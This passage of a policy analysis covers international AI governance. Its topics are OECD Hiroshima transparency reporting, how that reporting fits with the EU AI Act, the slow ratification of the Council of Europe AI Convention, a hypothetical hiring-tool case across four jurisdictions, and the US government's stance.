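A company whose pledge is missing may still be taking part. Anthropic told the Friends Group in March 2026 that it uses the framework to report on how it carries out its safety policy. No Chinese developer is on either list.

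Some companies could not report because the OECD accepted reports only from organisations in its member countries, in members of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group linked to the OECD), or in countries that adhere to its AI recommendation. Bogen and colleagues point out that this excluded organisations from 13 Friends Group countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia. A credit-scoring firm in Lagos might therefore have to obey the AI Act but be ineligible to file a Hiroshima report.

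The OECD analysed the first 20 reports in September 2025. Its findings, which the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises, include these:

- Developers of highly capable models described capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards.
- Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few had gone beyond pilots of watermarking and similar tools.
- Several participants found that preparing a report improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams.

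The same summary calls the framework "a quiet but significant revolution". Bogen and colleagues also see value in it, but they found most answers general and hard to verify. Companies described their testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. They tended to confirm that they had privacy policies without explaining, for example, how they hid personal details in training data. Some leading model developers mostly linked to documents on their own websites, which they can change later.

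The reports are therefore fair evidence that these companies have safety procedures, but weak evidence that the procedures work. The criticism comes from Brookings, which receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon and so has no obvious grudge against the companies.

Making the reports more useful could drive companies away. Participants told the OECD that they strongly opposed any ranking because it might penalise honest companies and discourage others from reporting. Their fear is reasonable, since the scheme is voluntary and a company that dislikes its score can leave. But without some way to compare reports, customers and regulators cannot easily tell whether a developer is careful or just good at writing reports.

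Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments could attract more participants by counting a meaningful report in a company's favour when they buy AI or award funding. This would probably help, but it would also make the reports less voluntary. If enough foreign contracts came to depend on them, some of the complaints about national laws that reach foreign developers would return in a milder form.

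### The 2026 round and the G7 summit

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026. Its questions are tailored to the roles of model developers, application developers and deployers. It combines tick-box answers with written explanations, which makes reports easier to compare. It also covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

More than 50 organisations pledged to use the new version. The OECD received 31 reports between June and September, according to its *Inside AI risk management*, so at least 20 organisations had not yet kept their pledge. The deadline for inclusion in the OECD's next analysis was originally 1 September, but the OECD has extended it to 15 January 2027.

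The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December, drew on responses in the new format. It found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents, and that 20 of those 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight described assessing the whole system around an agent, such as the tools it can use and the data it can reach. This finding is useful because those connections largely determine how much damage an agent can do. It would have been difficult to obtain from the first version's open questions, though it still depends on what companies chose to tell the OECD.

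The OECD also wants more small firms to take part. The organisations that pledged to do so include Zalando, an online fashion retailer, and RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. Their reports may help other businesses that use AI. But the number of participants can rise substantially without adding any information about the few companies that build the most powerful models.

The G7 digital ministers (2026) met in Paris the day after the launch. They commended the revised framework and promised discussions on making AI risk assessment methods easier to compare. They did not make reporting compulsory or set any consequence for not taking part.

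Digital matters made up a smaller share of the commitments at the Evian leaders' summit in June 2026 than they had the year before, according to the G7 Research Group (2026). But founders and chief executives of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, joined a working session for the first time. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reported that the leaders pledged closer coordination on advanced AI and asked officials to study its effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs.

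They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models. It could matter more to the dispute over foreign AI laws than the Hiroshima Code does. If access depended on US government approval, other governments might hesitate to impose rules that American companies disliked. The United States will hold the G7 presidency in 2027, which makes a move from voluntary reporting to binding rules less likely.

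### How far the Code connects with EU law

Many companies value the Hiroshima framework as a way to connect different national rules. Business at OECD, which represents business to the organisation, calls it a "promising potential tool" for coherent global governance. Salesforce argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that the framework reduces fragmentation. A developer would save work if one set of answers satisfied several regulators.

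The closest counterpart in the EU is its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing is voluntary, but the code sets out ways to meet duties that the AI Act imposes on companies whether or not they sign. In June 2026 CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared the EU rules with version 2.0 of the Hiroshima questionnaire. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter report that 80% of the questions concern matters that the EU rules cover, and that 58% of these align strongly or partially with the rules. About 46% of all the questions therefore align at least partially.

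Ségerie and Salter explain that a company can reuse the evidence it prepared for the AI Act in its Hiroshima report, and they see the framework as a complement to EU regulation. Reuse in the other direction is more limited. The OECD states that participation "does not constitute compliance or equivalence with other frameworks". A legislature could choose to accept the reports, but the EU has not done so in the AI Act. A provider that declines to sign the EU code must show compliance by other adequate means. It could submit the evidence it used for its Hiroshima report, and the Commission would judge that evidence against the Act.

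For a company already subject to the AI Act, a Hiroshima report mainly adds public disclosure. Customers and researchers anywhere can read it, whereas EU regulators must keep confidential much of what developers give them.

Governments are still exploring closer links between the Hiroshima AI Process and their own frameworks, and the process's Friends Group plans to study how they fit together. Japan's communications ministry, Singapore's media regulator and a South Korean preparatory school will lead the study, whose results will not be binding either.

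The Code may be more useful to a government that joins the Convention, since a Party may use voluntary measures to meet its duty to address the risks from private companies. Japan, for example, could ratify and cite the reports that nine Japanese organisations filed in 2025 as part of how it meets that duty. The reports would probably not be enough on their own, because the duty covers all private actors and most Japanese companies have never filed one.

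## From signature to a single ratification, September 2024 to December 2026

Japan signed the Convention in February 2025 but has not ratified it. The EU is the only signatory that has, and it did so on 15 May 2026 during a Committee of Ministers meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories, most recently Albania in June, and no second ratification. No government appears to have announced one by early December.

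The treaty is therefore not in force, although some websites have reported otherwise. In August 2025, Werner updated *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) to say that the treaty would take effect that November after ratifications by countries including the United Kingdom, France and Norway. None of the three has ratified it, and France has not signed it.

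### Where the missing ratifications could come from

Five signatories must ratify the treaty, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. It then takes effect on the first day of the month that follows a three-month waiting period, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). Four more ratifications in December 2026 would bring it into force on 1 April 2027 at the earliest.

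The EU counts towards the five required ratifications but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because it is not a member. Its 27 member states are members, but none has signed. The Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from their governments, decided in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) that only the EU should become a Party.

That leaves the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, of which 15 have signed: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have not. The fourth missing ratification could come from another of these states or from Canada, Israel, Japan, Uruguay or the United States.

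Ten of the fifteen already have strong reasons to follow EU law. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein take part in the EU's internal market through the European Economic Area (EEA), and the other seven are candidates for EU membership. These ten could bring the treaty into force without any country where a leading AI developer is based. The treaty would then mostly bind governments that expect to apply the AI Act anyway, and it would do little for the developers whose complaints made a treaty attractive.

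Ratification by the United Kingdom would make more difference, but the government has set no date for it. In a House of Lords exchange on 23 June, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lord Clement-Jones asked when the government would ratify the treaty and how it would implement it. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, answered neither question directly. She said that the Convention is flexible, creates no new human rights obligations and leaves room for "sector-led regulation". Given that response, the government will probably choose "other appropriate measures" for private companies, though it has not yet made an Article 3 declaration.

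According to Burkhalter (2026), in *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*, Switzerland's justice department is to prepare a draft law for public consultation by the end of 2026. The Swiss read the treaty as applying mainly to state bodies, and they want to amend laws sector by sector where possible. Parliament can consider a bill only after the consultation, so Swiss ratification in 2027 looks unlikely.

Norway declared when it signed that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private companies. The Norwegian government's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* gave late summer 2026 as the target for the country's main AI legislation, a national act based on the EU's. The law firm BAHR's *The EU AI Act* reports that the work has fallen behind, after close to 150 responses to the draft. Norway could ratify before the act is ready, but it would then need another way to apply those chapters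 to companies.

Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025. Neither has made a declaration. Because they are not Council of Europe members, their ratifications would not count toward the three that must come from members.

### The EU ratifies through the AI Act

France and Germany cannot ratify the Convention alongside the EU because of the AI Act. Under the EU's founding treaties, only the EU may conclude an agreement that could affect common EU rules or alter their scope. The European Commission argued that the Convention overlaps so heavily with the AI Act that this rule applies, and the ministers agreed. As a result, none of the 27 member states can provide any of the three ratifications the treaty needs.

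The EU will ask for 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. If it does not get them, the ministers' fallback is for the Commission to propose letting the member states join the treaty as well. This does not help the treaty enter into force, because the Conference will adopt its rules only afterwards.

Those rules require consensus, so any other Party could refuse the request. Refusing would gain it little, since up to 27 more European governments might then join, each with its own vote. If the first five Parties were the EU and four individual states, and the request were granted, the EU would cast 27 of the 31 votes. A Canadian complaint to the Conference about the AI Act would start at a disadvantage.

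The EU, the first to ratify the convention, promises in its declaration to apply Chapters II to VI to private companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. It will do this by implementing the AI Act, the law to which the convention is supposed to be an alternative, with support from other EU laws.

The Commission had never offered the treaty as a replacement. It gave three main reasons for ratifying:

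- The treaty would encourage a common international approach to regulating AI.
- It would give the EU a framework for working with other countries.
- It could reach places that the AI Act does not, since the Act covers only systems sold or used in the EU, whereas countries around the world can join the Convention.

The Commission called the two instruments "mutually reinforcing" and described the treaty as a common minimum that leaves stricter protection in place.

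The European Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. Its official summary emphasises protecting children from manipulative chatbots. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the two members who led the work, José Cepeda and Paulo Cunha, saw ratification as a way to uphold "a European model" based on human dignity, transparency and accountability. Critics of the Brussels effect fear something close to this, but the vote was on accepting an international agreement and gave the EU no new powers over foreign companies.

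Implementing a treaty through existing law is also common. The EU had just spent years writing a detailed AI law, and a second one would have created the duplication that companies complain about. The more interesting question is whether ratification strengthens the EU's claim to regulate foreign developers.

The Convention probably helps the EU defend the AI Act a little, because the EU can now say that the Act carries out an international commitment as well as protecting its own market. The Dutch database recorded no objections to the EU's declaration, but a declaration by one Party does not bind the others, even if they do not object.

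The declaration is also narrower than the Act, since it covers only companies that supply or use AI systems *in* the EU. The Lagos firm whose credit score reaches a European lender runs its system in Nigeria, but it may still fall under the AI Act because someone uses the output in the EU. The EU cannot easily cite the declaration to support applying the Act on the basis of output alone, which is the part of the Act that most needs support.

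### One hiring tool in four places

Suppose a developer in California licenses a general-purpose model to a separate software company, which builds it into a tool for ranking job applicants. Private employers use the tool in the EU, Norway, Ukraine and the United States, and a rejected applicant suspects that it marks women down. Suppose also that the Convention is in force and that Norway and Ukraine have ratified it without changing their declarations.

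| Place | What the Convention would require for these private companies | Who could act against the model developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Applying Chapters II to VI through the AI Act and other EU law | The European Commission, under the AI Act |
| Norway | Applying Chapters II to VI through national law | No AI regulator until Norway adopts the AI Act; courts and other regulators under existing law |
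| Ukraine | "Other appropriate measures" | Whoever Ukrainian law empowers |
| United States | Nothing, because it has not ratified | American courts and agencies, under domestic law |

EU law treats the hiring tool and the model separately. The tool counts as high-risk, so from December 2027 the software company and the employers will have to follow the postponed rules for high-risk systems, mostly supervised by national authorities.

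The Californian developer has its own duties as a model provider, such as giving companies that build on its model the technical information they need. The Commission can investigate a breach, fine the developer or restrict its model. To impose a fine, it would have to show that the developer had broken one of the rules for models, not merely that the hiring tool discriminated. These powers come from the AI Act, so the Commission has them whether or not the Convention takes effect.

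Norway's declaration creates a duty towards the applicant. Norway would have to ensure that private employers and their suppliers respect principles such as equality and transparency, and that someone seriously affected by an AI system can complain. But Norway would not gain any new power in California.

Adopting the AI Act would give Norway a stronger basis for regulating the tool. Norway has chosen its communications authority, Nkom, as the supervisor, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Norway*. But Europalov, a Norwegian service that tracks EU legislation, notes that the Act is not yet part of the EEA Agreement. It adds that the Commission handles cases against providers of general-purpose models, and that the EU's procedural rules for these cases give national authorities no new supervisory tasks. Nkom would therefore probably deal with the hiring tool and leave the model to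 others. Until Norway adopts the Act, the applicant would have to rely mainly on data protection and discrimination law, and her most obvious opponent would be the employer.

The AI Act also affected some Norwegian companies before Norway had adopted it. BAHR warns asset managers that the Act's transparency duties apply to them when people in the EU use their systems' output. For the same reason, the Act could apply to a recruiter in Oslo that uses AI to rank candidates for a company in Copenhagen.

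Ukraine has more freedom because it declared that it would take "other appropriate measures". It might rely on labour and discrimination law plus a voluntary code, and tell the Conference so in its first report. If a Ukrainian ministry used the same tool to hire civil servants, the Convention would apply in full, since no declaration can exempt public authorities. However, Ukraine has excluded territory under Russian occupation until the occupation ends.

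The Convention would not help an American applicant, who might still have a case under American law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a job seeker could pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which supplies hiring software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. A company that supplied only the underlying model would be one step further from the hiring decision and harder to sue.

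Of these authorities, the Commission has the clearest power over the developer in its role as a developer of AI models. It can threaten the developer's access to a market worth far more than a fine in Norway or Ukraine. The Convention would usefully make those two countries answerable for how they protect applicants, but neither could use it to make the developer hand over a document.

### The United States turns away

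The Biden administration signed the Convention on the day it opened for signature. The Trump administration has not ratified it, and as of October 2026 the Dutch database showed no withdrawal of the signature.

A signature has little legal effect by itself. A state that has signed a treaty does not yet have to carry out the treaty's duties, but it should not defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. In 2002 the United States said in a letter that it would not join the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. In January 2026 President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations. The list included the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, but not the AI Convention.

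The administration's most concrete sovereignty objection has been to foreign laws that reach American companies. At the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025, the day Canada and Japan signed the Convention, Vice President JD Vance criticised governments that were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology firms. Ten days later Trump signed a memorandum, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines and Penalties*. In it he objected that foreign governments had increasingly exercised extraterritorial authority over American companies, and he threatened tariffs in response to discriminatory or disproportionate burdens.

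A treaty might answer that objection, but the administration also dislikes much of the international work on AI. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, named the United Nations, the OECD and the G7 among the bodies that had proposed frameworks for AI. It said that too many of these efforts favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct. That September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

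The objections cover both routes, but they do not rule out every agreement. Vance called for international rules that help AI development, and the Action Plan supported cooperation among like-minded countries. None of these four statements mentions the Convention, and the complaint about centralised control fits it poorly because the treaty creates no international regulator and leaves each Party to decide how to deal with companies. The administration might still dislike the treaty's content, including its duties on equality and non-discrimination, or see no benefit in joining.

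At home, the US government now relies largely on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

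This would make it easier for the United States to ratify the Convention. A Party may use voluntary measures for private companies, so an American government could cite the Accord as part of its approach. It would still have to apply the treaty in full to its own agencies and their contractors.

The United States also makes decisions about AI that bind people elsewhere. In the June debate recorded in Hansard, Lord Markham pointed to recent American restrictions on foreigners' access to certain advanced models and asked how Britain would keep reliable access. Baroness Lloyd cited the government's AI hardware plan and a fund for sectors in which Britain is strong. The Convention would not secure that access, because it gives no country a right to use another's models.
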